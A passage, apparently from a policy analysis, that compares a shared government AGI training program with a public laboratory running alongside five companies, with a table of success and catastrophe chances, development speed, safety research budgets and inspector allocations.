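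The shared program takes over the 50 units that the companies use for research. The public program leaves those units with the companies and adds 10 new ones, half of them for safety. The table uses the earlier chances of success and catastrophe for programs with a shared flaw but independent accidents, and again gives the public laboratory a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

| | Shared training program | Public program beside five companies |
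|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one safe AGI (%) | 40 | 70 if it has the companies' shared flaw, 81 if it uses an independent method |
| Chance of at least one catastrophe (%) | 5 | 23 |
| Speed of the fastest developer (one company today = 1) | 5 with today's priorities, 1 with a speed limit | 1 |
| Units spent on safety research | 5 with today's priorities, 41 with a speed limit | 10 |
| Inspectors for each frontier developer, out of 36 | 36 | 6 |

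The public program is a good backup only if its method is independent of the companies' methods. The chance that at least one of the five companies succeeds is already 69 percent. A sixth laboratory with an independent method adds about 12 percentage points, while one that might share the companies' flaw adds less than one. The shared program offers no backup, but it leaves only one developer that could cause a catastrophe in training.

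The effect of a shared program on speed and safety depends almost entirely on its instructions. If it divided its computing power between capability and safety as the companies do, it would move five times as fast as any of them, but the country would do no more safety research and would have far less time to use the results. If the government held it to the speed of one company today, it would need only 9 units for capability and could spend the other 41 on safety, about eight times the present total. The public program doubles safety research whatever the companies do, but it doesn't slow them down. With 5 units for capability against each company's 9, it would make less progress in a year than a company makes in seven months, so it would fall further behind unless the companies shared their methods or it received more computing power.

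Under the shared program, a government could place all 36 inspectors with the team training the base model. However, it would have no second base model for comparison, and it would still have to monitor how companies adapted the first one. With a public program, each frontier developer would get six inspectors. The government would also employ researchers who had trained a frontier model themselves and could recognise a weak safety argument from a company. Because those researchers would be competing with the companies they helped to judge, the inspectors should not report to the director of the public laboratory.
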